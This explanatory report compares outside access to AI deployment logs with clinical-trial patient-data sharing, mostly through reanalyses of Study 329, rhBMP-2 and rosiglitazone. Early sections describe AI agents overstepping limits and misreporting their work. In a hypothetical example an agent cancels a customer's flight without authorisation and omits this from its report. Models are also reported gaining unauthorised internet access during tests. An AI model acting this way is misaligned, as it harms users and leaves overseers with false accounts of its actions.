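# What outside analysis of shared deployment logs could reveal about AI misbehaviour

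## What are deployment logs and patient-level trial data, and who may read them?

A deployment log records what people or other software asked an AI system in real use, and what the system answered and did. The companies that run AI models hold most of these logs, and outside researchers seldom read them. Access matters because models sometimes misbehave, meaning they break the instructions or evident intentions of their users or developer, or harm people. If a model deletes a customer's files and then reports that it finished without problems, the evidence is in a log that outsiders can read only with the company's permission.

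Medicine has had a similar arrangement for longer. Companies that test drugs and devices hold the detailed records of their trials, and for decades most doctors saw only the published results. The National Academy of Medicine's *Sharing Health Data* (2022) reports that two Yale researchers found about a third of completed clinical studies never reached the public. Since the early 2010s, several platforms have let independent researchers analyse the detailed records under controls.

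### What a deployment log holds

A deployment log records the prompt, which is the text that a user or a program sends, and the model's answer. Many models now also work as agents, which carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. An agent's log can include every tool call, with the command the agent issued and the result. Sometimes it includes the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts and that users often do not see. Logs also contain account details, the time, the model version and any safety flags.

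How much data a company keeps depends on the customer. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, also sells developers access to its models through an API. Its logs of API use may contain prompts, responses and the outputs of classifiers, which are programs that score text for signs of abuse. OpenAI deletes these logs after 30 days unless it must keep them longer for legal or safety reasons. Approved customers can keep their content out of the logs, with rare exceptions. OpenAI treats account information and usage statistics as separate "system data", so it may know who those customers are and how much they used the API without having any of the text.

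Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps a chat for up to two years if its automated systems flag it as a breach of the usage policy, and keeps the chat's safety scores for up to seven years. It may also strip identifying details from personal data and keep the result longer for research or statistics. Both companies' flags are mainly for catching human misuse, such as espionage or extortion, so a model's own misbehaviour may well go unflagged.

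Suppose a customer tells a travel company's AI agent to cancel a hotel in Lisbon and keep the flight. The agent cancels both, then reports that it has cancelled the hotel. The deployment log contains the customer's instruction, the two cancellation commands, the booking site's replies, the agent's closing message, the account number and a fraud score near zero.

Suppose the developer tries the same thing before release. Its engineers build a mock booking site, make up a customer, run the agent and save every step as a test transcript. A transcript is the full record of one conversation or one agent run, whether in deployment, testing or training. The test transcript might match the real customer's record line for line, but nobody lost a flight, and the engineers picked the situation, perhaps because they expected trouble there. A training transcript would record one of the thousands of attempts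 a model makes at the booking task while a program grades each attempt and the developer adjusts the model accordingly. Because of those adjustments, the released model may no longer do what the transcript shows.

An incident report is an account of one harmful or unauthorised event, written by the company or by someone affected. For the Lisbon case, it might be a single page, dated three weeks later, recording that an agent cancelled a flight without authorisation, the company refunded the customer, and the agent now asks for confirmation first. A reader learns what the company concluded but cannot check the commands or find out how many bookings the agent handled in total. Computing a rate requires that total, called the denominator, which is the number of runs, conversations or patients from which a set of events came.

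Public debate about AI incidents often fails to distinguish deployment logs from records of tests. In 2026 Anthropic published an account of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to the open internet, which it found by scanning about 481 million transcripts. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* shows that all four happened during cybersecurity tests, so the account gives no direct evidence about customer use. In a letter that August, Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, asked Anthropic to publish "the logs" of incidents it had disclosed in July, which were also records of tests. Casar complained in September that Anthropic had answered the letter but had not released the logs.

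Even inside a company, access to deployment logs can be limited to a few people. In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, including for business customers who had arranged for it to keep nothing, though it has since offered some of them a temporary exemption. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no staff can read those conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags it, and a tamper-proof log records each access. OpenAI has one retention scheme that rules out human review unless the law requires it, and another that lets its staff read flagged content when they need to investigate a severe risk.

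OpenAI gives business and education customers logs and metadata from their own ChatGPT workspaces. Anthropic plans to let business customers hold the retained monitoring data in cloud storage they control, an option that *Covered Models* says will roll out in phases from autumn 2026. A researcher who wanted those records might have to ask the customer as well as Anthropic. Independent researchers, who are neither staff nor customers, depend for now on what a company chooses to offer, though some proposals would give them a standing right of access.

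### Patient-level data

Patient-level data, also called individual participant data, are the separate records of each participant in a clinical trial. Each row of a spreadsheet might record one patient's visit, with a code number in place of a name, the treatment, the patient's age, the day of the trial, a blood pressure reading and any side effects. Hollis, Fletcher and colleagues (2016), in *Best practice for analysis of shared clinical trial data*, distinguish raw variables from derived ones. Raw variables come straight from medical notes, test results or the case report form, on which trial staff enter each patient's details. Derived variables are computed from the raw ones by a rule. "Responded to treatment" is usually derived, and an outsider who receives only that column has to trust the sponsor's rule.

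A journal article reduces all this to a few pages of averages and percentages. The clinical study report, a sponsor's full technical account of a trial, is far longer and more detailed, but it contains only the analyses that the sponsor ran. To run a different one, a researcher needs the patient-level data. Some platforms offer both the reports and the data, and Yale School of Public Health's *Yale University Open Data Access (YODA)* (2026) advises applicants to decide early which they need.

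Outside researchers usually receive an altered version of the sponsor's data. Hollis and colleagues list the usual changes. Data holders mask calendar dates and keep only the time between events, they may group together everyone above 89, and in some regions privacy rules lead them to drop certain patients. Without calendar dates, a researcher could be unable to tell whether asthma attacks follow the seasons.

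### One request, from search to publication

Researchers usually get such data through a controlled-access platform, a service that gives approved researchers sensitive data for a stated purpose under a contract. The Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project began in 2011, when the device maker Medtronic commissioned two independent analyses of its trials of a bone-growth product (Ross, Waldstreicher and colleagues, 2018, *Overview and experience of the YODA Project with clinical trial data sharing*). The project now lists over 500 trials. ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com opened in January 2014 with five drug companies as its first sponsors, according to its own history, *Advancing Human Healthcare Through Accessible Trial Data and Analytics* (2020). Vivli followed in 2018 and by October 2026 listed 8,711 studies from 59 contributors (Vivli, 2026).

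Suppose an epidemiologist suspects that an arthritis drug caused more infections in patients over 70 than the published trial suggested. She goes to Vivli to request the trial's patient-level data. The steps below follow Vivli's *How-To* (2026) unless another source is cited. She searches the catalogue by drug or condition and finds the trial's listing, which gives its design, size and sponsor but no patient data. If the trial were not listed, she could send an enquiry, which the company answers at its discretion. She adds the trial to a request form and writes a proposal with a statistical analysis plan, her funding, any conflicts of interest and the names of her team, which must include a qualified statistician.

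Vivli's staff then check that the form is complete, the company that contributed the trial checks whether it can meet the request, and an independent panel or scientific committee judges the proposal on its merits. Some studies skip one of these steps. The panel can approve the proposal, reject it with advice to resubmit, or reject it outright. Under Vivli's *Independent Review Panel Charter* (2025), the company cannot overturn the panel's decision.

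The platforms differ most in how they review requests. At ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com, the sponsor reviews a proposal before the panel does and can turn it down, for instance because it competes with the sponsor's own publication plan. The platform's guide, *Review of Requests*, gives an expected decision time of about 90 days and offers no appeal. YODA makes the final decision itself, and its reviewers do not know who the applicant or funder is.

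If the panel approves, the epidemiologist's university signs a data use agreement, which Vivli will not negotiate, and she completes a short training course. *Data Sharing Agreement*, ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com's summary of its own contract, gives a fair idea of what researchers sign. They may use the data only for the agreed purpose, and may not download it or try to identify participants. They must report any safety concern to the sponsor and the regulators as soon as they find it, and publish within a year of finishing the analysis.

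The company now anonymises the data and uploads it to a secure analysis environment, a remote workspace where outsiders can analyse the data but cannot take the raw records away. Statistical software such as R and Stata is already installed. When the epidemiologist wants a table for her article, she asks to export it, and Vivli checks it for anything that might expose a participant. Vivli does let researchers download the data from some studies. According to *Access to Data*, sponsors at ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com stay out of a research team's workspace unless the team asks for help. Without a rule like this, a company could watch a critic's analysis while it was under way.

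The epidemiologist sends her article to Vivli at least 30 days before she submits it to a journal, and Vivli passes it to the company. She can ignore the company's comments on the science. The company may also ask her to delete information that the contract defines as confidential. Vivli later posts the citation and her analysis plan on its website. If she has nothing publishable, she still has to file a summary of her results, which Vivli posts instead.

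Her project is a reanalysis, which returns to a study's original question and uses the same data to check its conclusion. She is testing whether the drug was as safe as the trial reported. Using the same records to study how arthritis progresses in smokers would be a secondary analysis, which uses a study's data to answer a different question. Researchers can also combine trials. *Obtaining and managing data sets for individual participant data meta-analysis* (Ventresca, Schünemann and colleagues, 2020) describes pooled analyses that merge every participant's record from several trials into one dataset. Pooling the records takes far more work than combining only the summary estimate from each trial, but it lets researchers apply the same definitions throughout and see whether a treatment works differently in different kinds of patient.

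The epidemiologist has read the published result before she starts her analysis, so she could unintentionally favour whichever analysis overturns it. Hollis and colleagues therefore regard findings from shared trial data as exploratory. They advise researchers to write down their plan before they see the data, and to reproduce the trial's main result before trying anything new. Most of these authors worked for drug companies, which have their own reasons to discount outside findings, but the statistical point is sound.

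### Where the comparison breaks down

A trial begins with a protocol, a document that sets in advance who may take part, what treatment they get and what the staff will measure. In trials meant to confirm that a medicine works, statisticians write the analysis plan, commonly tens or hundreds of pages long, before they know which patients received which treatment. An outsider can check the published result against the plan. A deployment log has no protocol by default. Users ask for whatever they like, and the researcher has to decide afterwards what counts as misbehaviour. The model also keeps changing; Anthropic's list of covered models shows three versions of Claude Fable between June and November 2026.

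Trial staff also have a fixed list of participants, so they know how many people enrolled and how many dropped out. Deployment logs lack a complete list of conversations. Some customers' conversations never enter the log. Where Anthropic's 30-day rule applies, the company deletes most of the rest after a month but can keep those its systems flagged. A researcher who arrives in the third month might find the flagged conversations but have no way to tell how many ordinary ones there had been.

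Deployment logs also lack a control group. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the drug, so a large difference between the groups is probably due to the drug. People who give an AI agent unrestricted access to their computers differ in many ways from people who approve each step, so if the first group suffers more damage, the model may not be the cause. Companies could partly fix this by randomly assigning users to two versions of a model and recording beforehand which outcomes they would count. The resulting logs would be much like trial data.

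Deployment logs lack the kind of consent that covers trial data, and this is hard to fix. Trial participants agree to take part in research, and sponsors at ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com generally check that a new proposal is compatible with that agreement. Someone who accepts a chatbot's terms of service has given much weaker permission, and a colleague whose emails an agent reads during a task has given none.

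A log can, however, record behaviour more directly than trial data can. Trial data contain what staff wrote down about a patient, so a side effect that nobody asked about or mentioned is missing. A log can contain the agent's exact command alongside the instruction it was supposed to follow. Anyone who opens the Lisbon log can see that the agent cancelled the flight and left this out of its closing message. The log probably does not record whether the customer then missed a wedding.

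## Which published trial findings changed when outsiders reanalysed the patient data?

Outsiders with patient-level data overturned the published conclusions of one well-known antidepressant trial, Study 329. They also changed the assessment of benefits and harms for a bone-growth protein and, less conclusively, for a diabetes drug. A journal editor who examined authors' spreadsheets and a student who opened a data file he found online both discovered apparently invented patients, though neither did so through the controlled-access platforms. In most of these cases somebody already suspected a problem, so they are a poor guide to how often reanalysis changes a conclusion.

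### Study 329: paroxetine in adolescents

In 2001 the psychiatrist Martin Keller and colleagues published a trial of paroxetine, an antidepressant sold as Paxil and Seroxat. SmithKline Beecham, now part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), sponsored the trial. Twelve centres randomly assigned 275 adolescents with major depression to eight weeks of paroxetine, imipramine (an older antidepressant) or a placebo. The article reported that paroxetine was safe and effective for adolescents.

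The first serious challenge came in 2004, when New York's attorney general sued GSK for consumer fraud, alleging that it had suppressed and misreported trial data on depressed children, as *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* recounts. Documents from litigation showed that a medical communications company had ghostwritten the 2001 article. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, critics who studied the documents argued in 2008 that the trial had failed on both efficacy and safety. One of them, Jon Jureidini, later joined the reanalysis.

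In June 2013 the researchers who ran RIAT (restoring invisible and abandoned trials) asked GSK whether it meant to correct any of its misreported trials, including Study 329. RIAT encourages outsiders to publish their own account of a trial if its sponsor will not. GSK gave no sign that it would publish a correction, so Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues published their own account in *Restoring Study 329* (2015).

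GSK approved their analysis plan that December and gave them remote access to the patient-level data. The clinical study report was already on GSK's public website. After further negotiation, the company also gave them access to the case report forms, about 77,000 pages.

The outsiders' efficacy calculations matched those in the company's own report. The protocol's two main measures both came from the Hamilton scale, a standard score for the severity of depression. Average scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on placebo. Paroxetine's advantage over placebo was therefore 1.6 points, less than the 4 points the protocol had set as the smallest difference that would matter to patients. Chance could easily explain the differences between the groups. On the second measure, 67% of patients responded to treatment on paroxetine and 55% on placebo, a difference that chance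 could also explain.

The 2001 article's positive results came from four other measures, none of which appears in any version of the protocol. According to the clinical study report, these measures belonged to an analysis plan drawn up about two months before anyone learned which patients had taken which drug. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for that plan and never received it. They also found that the company had skipped an overall test of whether the three groups differed and reported only comparisons between pairs of groups. Although statisticians disagree about whether the overall test has to come first, as Le Noury and colleagues acknowledge, the protocol required it and allowed the paired comparisons only if it was positive.

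The harms were harder to check, because a patient's complaint went through several stages before it reached the journal. The doctor described it in ordinary words on the case report form. The company copied that description into a listing and gave it a standard label from its own coding dictionary. It then counted the labels for the clinical study report, and the journal article included only events that affected more than 5% of patients. Information could disappear at any of these stages. For example, if doctors described agitation in five different ways and each description got its own label, a problem affecting more than 10% of patients could fall below the 5% cut-off under every label.

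For the reanalysis, coders recoded the verbatim terms with MedDRA, the dictionary that drug regulators now use. They did this before anyone added the drug names to the spreadsheet. The company's dictionary had placed suicidal thoughts and acts under "emotional lability", while MedDRA has labels for suicidal ideation and attempted suicide. The 2001 article had also combined psychiatric events with headaches and dizziness, which were common in every group, under the heading "nervous system". Removing the headaches and dizziness reduces the article's count from 115 to 61 events for paroxetine and from 65 to 15 for placebo.

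The team then read the case report forms of 93 patients, mainly those who had left the trial early or become suicidal. They read no more because the remote system displayed only one page at a time. For the paroxetine patients in this group, the forms contained 159 adverse events, while the company's listing had 136. The team also changed some of the recorded reasons for leaving, based on the forms. According to the reanalysis, five paroxetine patients left the eight-week phase because of suicidality, compared with none in the company's report.

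| | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adverse events, 2001 article | 265 | 340 | 207 |
| Adverse events, clinical study report | 338 | 493 | 277 |
| Adverse events, reanalysis | 481 | 552 | 330 |
| Patients with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour, 2001 article | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| The same, clinical study report | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| The same, reanalysis | 11 | 4 | 2 |

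Relabelling explains only part of the rise from 5 suicidal patients to 11. The reanalysis also covered the period when patients were coming off the drug, and Le Noury and colleagues name three cases that others might code differently. The team drew all 11 cases from the clinical study report, which anybody could have read on GSK's website, although *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* credits the case report forms with the recategorisation. The forms added missing events and some of the real reasons why patients left the trial.

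Two members of the team had worked against GSK in litigation. David Healy was an expert witness for people suing the company over paroxetine, and a law firm had paid Jureidini to analyse documents in a class action over Study 329. The team also chose the coding dictionary, because the protocol didn't name one. But they coded the events without knowing which drug each patient had taken, and posted their tables and working notes so that others could recode the events.

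GSK defended the article in 2013, before the reanalysis, writing that it "accurately reflects the honestly-held views of the clinical investigator authors" and rejecting the charge that it was false, fraudulent or misleading. Evidence from other trials is closer to the reanalysis than to the article. *Antidepressants in Children and Adolescents* reproduces a pooled estimate for paroxetine in these age groups that shows a small benefit of 0.16 standard deviations, but the uncertainty ranges from a large benefit to a moderate disadvantage.

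### rhBMP-2: two teams with the same data

Surgeons often fuse vertebrae with bone taken from the patient's hip. Medtronic's Infuse contains a protein, rhBMP-2, that makes new bone grow, so the patient can avoid the hip graft. The early company-sponsored articles covered 780 patients and reported no adverse events from the protein. In 2011 the surgeon Eugene Carragee and colleagues compared those articles with documents from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and other sources. They estimated that the risk of complications was 10 to 50 times the original estimates. Some critics also feared that the protein might cause cancer.

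That August, Medtronic agreed to give its data to the YODA Project. YODA invited proposals and chose two teams with long experience of reviewing medical evidence, at the University of York in England and Oregon Health & Science University. Both teams received equal funding and the same questions and records, which covered 2,091 patients in 17 trials. They did not discuss their methods with each other, and they sent questions for Medtronic through YODA. A Medtronic representative could comment on the draft reports before publication.

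*Comparison of two independent systematic reviews of trials* (Low, Ross and colleagues, 2017) later compared the two sets of results. The table gives relative risks, where 1 means no difference between rhBMP-2 and the comparison treatment. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, roughly the values that fit the data. If a range includes 1, chance could explain the difference.

| Outcome | York | Oregon |
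| --- | --- | --- |
| Successful fusion at 24 months | 1.14 (1.03 to 1.25) | From the front: 1.05 (0.88 to 1.24). From the back: 1.16 (0.96 to 1.41) |
| Cancer by 24 months | Not reported | 3.45 (1.98 to 6.00) |
| Cancer by 48 months | 1.98 (0.86 to 4.54) | 1.82 (0.84 to 3.95) |

The two teams' estimates of how much the protein helps bones to fuse are close, although their conclusions seem to differ. York combined all the operations after finding no sign that the surgical approach made a difference. Oregon analysed operations from the front and from the back separately because their risks differ, so each of its estimates was based on fewer patients and had a wider range of uncertainty. Oregon's figure for surgery from the back is slightly higher than York's overall figure, but only York's is statistically significant. York also obtained patient-level data from an extra trial that Medtronic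 had not funded.

The cancer figures differ mainly because Oregon reported an earlier time point. By 48 months neither team could rule out chance. The cancers were few and of various types, so Oregon itself advised caution about the threefold increase at 24 months.

The teams reached fairly similar conclusions about whether to use rhBMP-2. The York team concluded that it made fusion more likely but reduced pain by too little to matter, and increased pain soon after surgery. The Oregon team found that rhBMP-2 had no proven clinical advantage over a bone graft and struggled to identify any patients who clearly should receive it. The Oregon team also concluded that early journal articles had misrepresented both benefits and harms, partly by reporting results selectively.

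Low and colleagues see the differences as a reason to let more than one team analyse the same data. They had a stake in the answer, since their co-authors included people from YODA and both review teams, and they could not agree on how much the differences mattered. Still, surgeons might have read that there was a significant cancer signal and no significant gain in fusion if only Oregon had received the data, or a significant gain in fusion and no significant cancer signal if only York had.

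### Rosiglitazone and heart attacks

In May 2007 the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski combined 42 trials of rosiglitazone (Avandia), a GSK diabetes drug with sales of about $3.3 billion in 2006. They found that patients on the drug had 43% higher odds of a heart attack, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 98%, according to *Rosiglitazone and implications for pharmacovigilance* (Kazi, 2007). They did not have patient-level data and relied heavily on summaries that GSK had put online after settling the New York lawsuit over a different drug, paroxetine.

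In 2010, European regulators suspended rosiglitazone and the FDA restricted it. GSK maintained that the drug did not cause heart attacks. In its response to a US Senate committee's staff report that year, GSK argued that none of the randomised trials it cited showed a statistically significant link.

A Yale-led team later requested patient-level data through ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com and found 33 suitable trials there, with 21,156 patients (Wallach, Wang and colleagues, 2020, *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data*). Most of the trials were short and had not been designed to test effects on the heart, so this was a secondary analysis. Four of the researchers picked out the terms in each trial's list of adverse events that indicated a heart attack, heart failure or death.

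Earlier pooled analyses had used GSK's summaries of 29 of these trials. In 26 of the 29, Wallach and colleagues counted more heart attacks in the patient-level data than in the summaries. They suggest the earlier analysts lacked the information needed to classify every event. A summary often gives one total for a group of related outcomes, and a published article may leave out uncommon harms. Someone with the full list of events can look for each term that might mean a heart attack.

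However, a longer list of search terms can also raise the count even if nobody hid anything. The trials did not all use the same terms, and the team acknowledge that they may have misclassified some events. In five trials they found fewer deaths from heart disease than were listed in the summaries, which different definitions might explain but deliberate underreporting would not.

Where a trial had both patient-level data and a summary, the two gave broadly similar estimates of the drug's risk despite the extra heart attacks, presumably because these were spread across both treatment groups. Across the 33 trials, rosiglitazone patients had 17% higher odds of a heart attack, with an interval from 8% lower to 51% higher. The result was clearer for heart failure, at 54% higher odds (14% to 109%), but the FDA had already warned about that in 2001 and 2006.

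The method of combining the trials also affected the result. The team's raw totals show no excess of heart attacks, heart failure and deaths combined, with 2.3 events per 100 patients on rosiglitazone and 2.4 per 100 on other treatments. But the trials differed in length and in how they divided their patients, so the right approach is to compare the groups within each trial and then combine the comparisons. This approach gave 33% higher odds of these events on rosiglitazone. For heart attacks alone, Nissen and Wolski's statistical method gave an increase of 30%, which was just statistically significant. Wallach and colleagues preferred a different method because many of the trials had groups of unequal size. When they added summaries from 103 other trials, the increase in heart attacks shrank to 9%.

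After publication, questions arose about the number of events in the article, and a correction followed in 2021. The team tried to trace the problem but no longer had the files. Their contract had ended at about the time they submitted the article, and GSK was moving its data to another platform, as they explained in The BMJ's *The opportunities (and challenges) of using shared clinical trial data* (2021). They could not determine whether the error was in their own analysis or in the files they had received. The article also contains a small inconsistency. Of 29 trials, it reports more heart attacks in 26, the same number in three and fewer in one, which adds up to 30. The finding that patient records contain events missing from summaries is plausible, but the figure of 26 out of 29 is weak evidence for it.

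The FDA asked the Duke Clinical Research Institute to reassess the outcomes in RECORD, GSK's long trial of rosiglitazone's effects on the heart. According to *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada*, Duke confirmed the original finding that the drug did not increase heart attacks, strokes or deaths from heart disease. The FDA began to lift its restrictions on the drug in 2013. Critics have continued to object to how GSK designed and ran the trial, which reassessing the outcomes could not change.

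### Invented patients

John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and an editor at the journal *Anaesthesia*, looked for false data in 526 trials submitted to the journal between February 2017 and March 2020. He had a spreadsheet with a row for each patient for 153 of them, and only the manuscript, with its averages and percentages, for the other 373. In 2021 he reported finding false data in 67 of the trials with spreadsheets (44%) and 6 of the others (2%). He judged 40 of the trials with spreadsheets, but only 3 of the others, too flawed for anyone to trust, and called these "zombie" trials.

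A spreadsheet can contain values copied from one group of patients to another, or the same sequence repeated further down a column. Averaging the rows usually hides the copying. A forger also has to invent far more numbers for a spreadsheet than for a table in an article, so there are more chances to make a mistake.

The gap between 44% and 2% probably exaggerates how much the spreadsheets helped to expose bad trials. The journal's editors at first requested data when something about a trial worried them, and later did so routinely for trials from certain countries, so the trials with spreadsheets may have included more bad ones to begin with. Carlisle also made the judgements alone and knew which trials had come with patient-level data. Even so, selection would have to be very strong to explain a difference of that size. Most of these trials were in unpublished manuscripts, so checking the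 data often changed the decision whether to publish them.

Doctors were already using the results in the ivermectin case. Ivermectin is a cheap drug against parasites, and early in the Covid-19 pandemic several trials suggested that it saved lives. One of the most influential, by a team in Egypt led by Ahmed Elgazzar, reported a large fall in deaths. The team posted it online in 2020 without peer review. Jack Lawrence, a medical student in London, noticed copied passages in the text. He then found what appeared to be the trial's patient data on a file-sharing site and guessed the file's password, which was 1234.

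In July 2021, the Guardian reported that Lawrence and others had found discrepancies between the trial article and the patient file. The article reported four deaths among patients with mild or moderate illness who received standard treatment, but the file contained none. Most of the patients who died did so before the trial's stated start date. At least 79 records looked like copies of other patients' records. The website that hosted the article withdrew it that month.

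In *The lesson of ivermectin* (2021), a letter in *Nature Medicine*, Lawrence and four colleagues urged reviewers to ask for patient-level data from every trial and inspect it themselves, even if they intended to combine only the published totals. Reviewers had combined the Egyptian results with those of other trials without seeing patient-level data from any of them. One such review, by Andrew Hill and colleagues, had reported 56% fewer deaths among patients with moderate or severe illness who took ivermectin. Hill's team later excluded trials that looked fraudulent or badly run, and the survival benefit disappeared. Lawrence and colleagues also raised doubts about an Iranian trial whose groups seemed to differ too much at the start to have been properly randomised. Its lead author, Morteza Niaee, defended the results when the BBC questioned him.

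### Four kinds of discovery

The patient records of Study 329 helped to expose **miscoded harms**. GSK gave the outside researchers access to the case report forms through its remote system, but only after they had pressed for them. Researchers need the doctor's original wording to find a wrong label, and they may no longer get it. According to Vivli's *Our Members*, GSK removes the doctor's wording of an adverse event from trials it shares on that platform wherever a standard term exists. Someone who received a trial in that form could count cases of "emotional lability" but could not discover that some were suicide attempts. An AI company would create the same problem if it shared its own safety labels for an agent's runs but withheld the transcripts.

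The platforms contributed more to finding **uncounted events** than to any other kind of discovery. Wallach and colleagues looked for them through ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com, and the case report forms from Study 329 revealed more. Carragee's team took another route, finding gaps in the reporting of rhBMP-2's harms partly from FDA documents before YODA received any data. YODA then let two teams assess the product's benefits and risks from individual patient records.

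**Changes to the outcome measures** in Study 329 came to light largely through the courts, several years before outsiders saw the patient-level data. To find such changes, a reader needs the protocol and the sponsor's full clinical study report to check whether the measures in the article are the ones the sponsor promised. Le Noury and colleagues said they had needed only the clinical study report to reanalyse efficacy.

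Carlisle found **invented records** while working at a journal, and others were found in a file on the open internet, but none of the platform cases here involved them. One likely reason is that the platforms mostly hold trials by large companies, whose data regulators may inspect, while the suspect trials came mainly from hospitals and universities. Changes companies make before sharing data could also hide some of the signs. GSK, for example, shifts each patient's dates by a different amount to protect privacy. A researcher could still spot copied rows in such a file, but could not tell that a patient had died before the trial began.

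## How often does reanalysis change a trial's conclusion?

About a third of the reanalyses published by early 2014 reached a different conclusion from the original trial. Researchers who instead chose a sample of trials and asked for the data have overturned none of the conclusions they could check, but they received usable data for only about one trial in seven.

### Published reanalyses

In *Reanalyses of randomized clinical trial data* (2014), Ebrahim, Sohani and colleagues searched a large database of medical articles and found 37 reanalyses of randomised trials. In 13 of them (35%), the conclusion about which patients doctors should treat, or how many, differed from the original article's.

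Unlike the famous cases, nine of the 13 reanalyses that disagreed with the original trial implied that doctors should treat more patients. Three implied that they should treat different patients, and one that they should treat fewer. Fully independent authors carried out five of the 37 reanalyses. The other 32 had at least one author from the original team, who might have been more interested in finding a benefit they had missed than in withdrawing one they had reported.

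The 35% also probably overestimates the rate for reanalyses in general. Journals have little reason to publish a reanalysis that confirms a known result, so many confirmations may never appear. The number of unpublished confirmations is unknown, but if there were 100, the true rate would be 13 in 137, or about 9%.

### Surveys that chose the trials first

A researcher can avoid this problem by choosing the trials before anyone knows how the reanalysis will turn out. Naudet, Sakarovitch and colleagues did this in *Data sharing and reanalysis of randomized controlled trials in leading biomedical journals* (2018), with 37 trials from The BMJ and PLOS Medicine, which both required authors to share their data. They received usable data for 17. One researcher then repeated the analysis of each trial's primary outcome, the measure chosen as its main test, as the article described it.

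The results matched fully for 14 trials. In two more, the numbers differed but the conclusion did not change. In one of these, a trial of a brief therapy for people who had attempted suicide, the authors had counted repeat attempts by one patient as if they came from different patients. The article on the remaining trial did not explain its statistical adjustments clearly enough for anyone to repeat them, and its authors did not reply to questions.

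Siebert, Gaba and colleagues (2022) ran a harder test in *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency*. They drew 62 trials at random from the 292 main studies behind medicines that the European Commission approved between 2017 and 2019, and obtained data for 10. Their analyst had the protocol and the data but not the published results or the company's statistical analysis plan, so had to make many of the analysis choices afresh. All 10 conclusions held, though five of the trials needed a further step, in which the analyst received the company's plan and corrected any departures from it.

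The third survey, *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals* (Bergeat, Lombard and colleagues, 2022), covered ten leading surgical journals. It included 65 trials from before July 2018 and 65 from afterwards. That month, an international committee of editors began requiring authors to state whether they would share data. The researchers obtained two datasets from each period, and all four reanalyses matched the original results.

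| Survey | Trials chosen | Usable datasets | Conclusion held | Not checked | Share of all conclusions that could be right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naudet and colleagues | 37 | 17 | 16 | 21 | 43% to 100% |
| Siebert and colleagues | 62 | 10 | 10 | 52 | 16% to 100% |
| Bergeat and colleagues | 130 | 4 | 4 | 126 | 3% to 100% |

The last column shows the range of possible results, from every unchecked conclusion being right to every one being wrong. Neither extreme is likely, but we cannot narrow the range from the surveys. Even if 13 of the 52 trials missing from the European sample had reached the wrong conclusion, Siebert and colleagues would still have reproduced all ten trials they reanalysed. Outsiders would be in the same position if an AI company chose a small part of its logs to share with them.

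Siebert and colleagues' headline result is that only 16% of trials were reproduced, because they count a trial as not reproduced if outsiders cannot get the data. This is a reasonable measure of how much outsiders can verify, but readers could easily mistake it for a finding that 84% of the trials were wrong.

Even for the trials that authors did share, the three teams together checked only 30 conclusions. All 30 held, but there would be about a one in five chance of that if 5% of such conclusions were wrong.

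More recent counts are scarce. Naudet began a survey of 62 trials listed on Vivli, YODA and ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com. Siebert and colleagues reported that they had already received agreement to share 90% of the data for these trials. That would have avoided most refusals, though companies still choose which trials to list. Delays in peer review and contracts stopped the work, and Naudet withdrew the data request in early 2024. Naudet reports in *Inferential reproducibility of therapeutic research* that the first analyst had by then reanalysed 21 trials and reproduced 18 (86%). A second statistician still had to check the other three, so the figure could rise.

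In *Supporting reanalysis and reuse of clinical trial data* (Burgwinkel, Chiam and colleagues, 2026), five teams of doctoral students analysed the same German trial of a rectal cancer treatment. Most reproduced its main findings, with help from the original investigators. This is encouraging for the trial, but we can't estimate how often reanalysis changes a conclusion from a single trial.

Naudet took part in all three completed surveys as well as the unfinished one. Another group might have judged the borderline cases differently.

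### What counts as a change

How often the 37 published reanalyses changed a trial's conclusion depends heavily on the definition of a change. Thirteen reached a new clinical conclusion. Statistical significance changed in four (11%), the direction of the treatment's effect in four, and its size in two. Those changes account for at most ten reanalyses, so at least three of the 13 new clinical conclusions involved none of them and apparently came from a different interpretation of much the same result.

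Siebert and colleagues did not count a result as reproduced if it was statistically significant in the original analysis but not in the reanalysis, or vice versa. If the effect sizes differed by more than 0.1 standard deviations, the team discussed whether the difference mattered to patients. In a trial of the antidepressant esketamine, the effect on relapse was 0.45 in the original and 0.57 in the reanalysis, which they considered a minor difference. They also counted two trials of the diabetes drug semaglutide as reproduced for similar reasons. If they had used 0.1 as a strict cut-off, three of the ten trials would have failed. The company behind the semaglutide trials told them that an exact match was impossible because it had altered the data to protect patients' privacy.

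Naudet and colleagues planned to fail any trial whose figures were off by more than 2%, but dropped the rule after a few reanalyses because they found it sometimes meaningless. Stricter rules can produce much lower reproduction rates. *The academic impact of Open Science*, a review of research on data sharing, describes how Hardwicke and colleagues checked 35 articles from a psychology journal, allowing a 10% margin on each number. They matched 95% of the numbers, but 13 of the articles (37%) contained at least one they could not reproduce.

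The reanalysis method matters as much as the definition. Most of the reanalyses that Ebrahim and colleagues collected changed the original method. Eighteen used a different statistical approach, and 12 defined or measured the outcome differently. Naudet and colleagues repeated each published analysis on data that the original team had already cleaned and coded, so they were bound to get about the same answer unless somebody had made a calculation mistake.

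A reanalysis can match the original result and still prove little, as one of the surgical trials shows. Data were missing for 115 of its 203 patients, and the original analysis included only the other 88. Bergeat and colleagues analysed the same 88, got the same result and classed the trial as fully reproduced. Someone who investigated the missing data might have reached a different conclusion.

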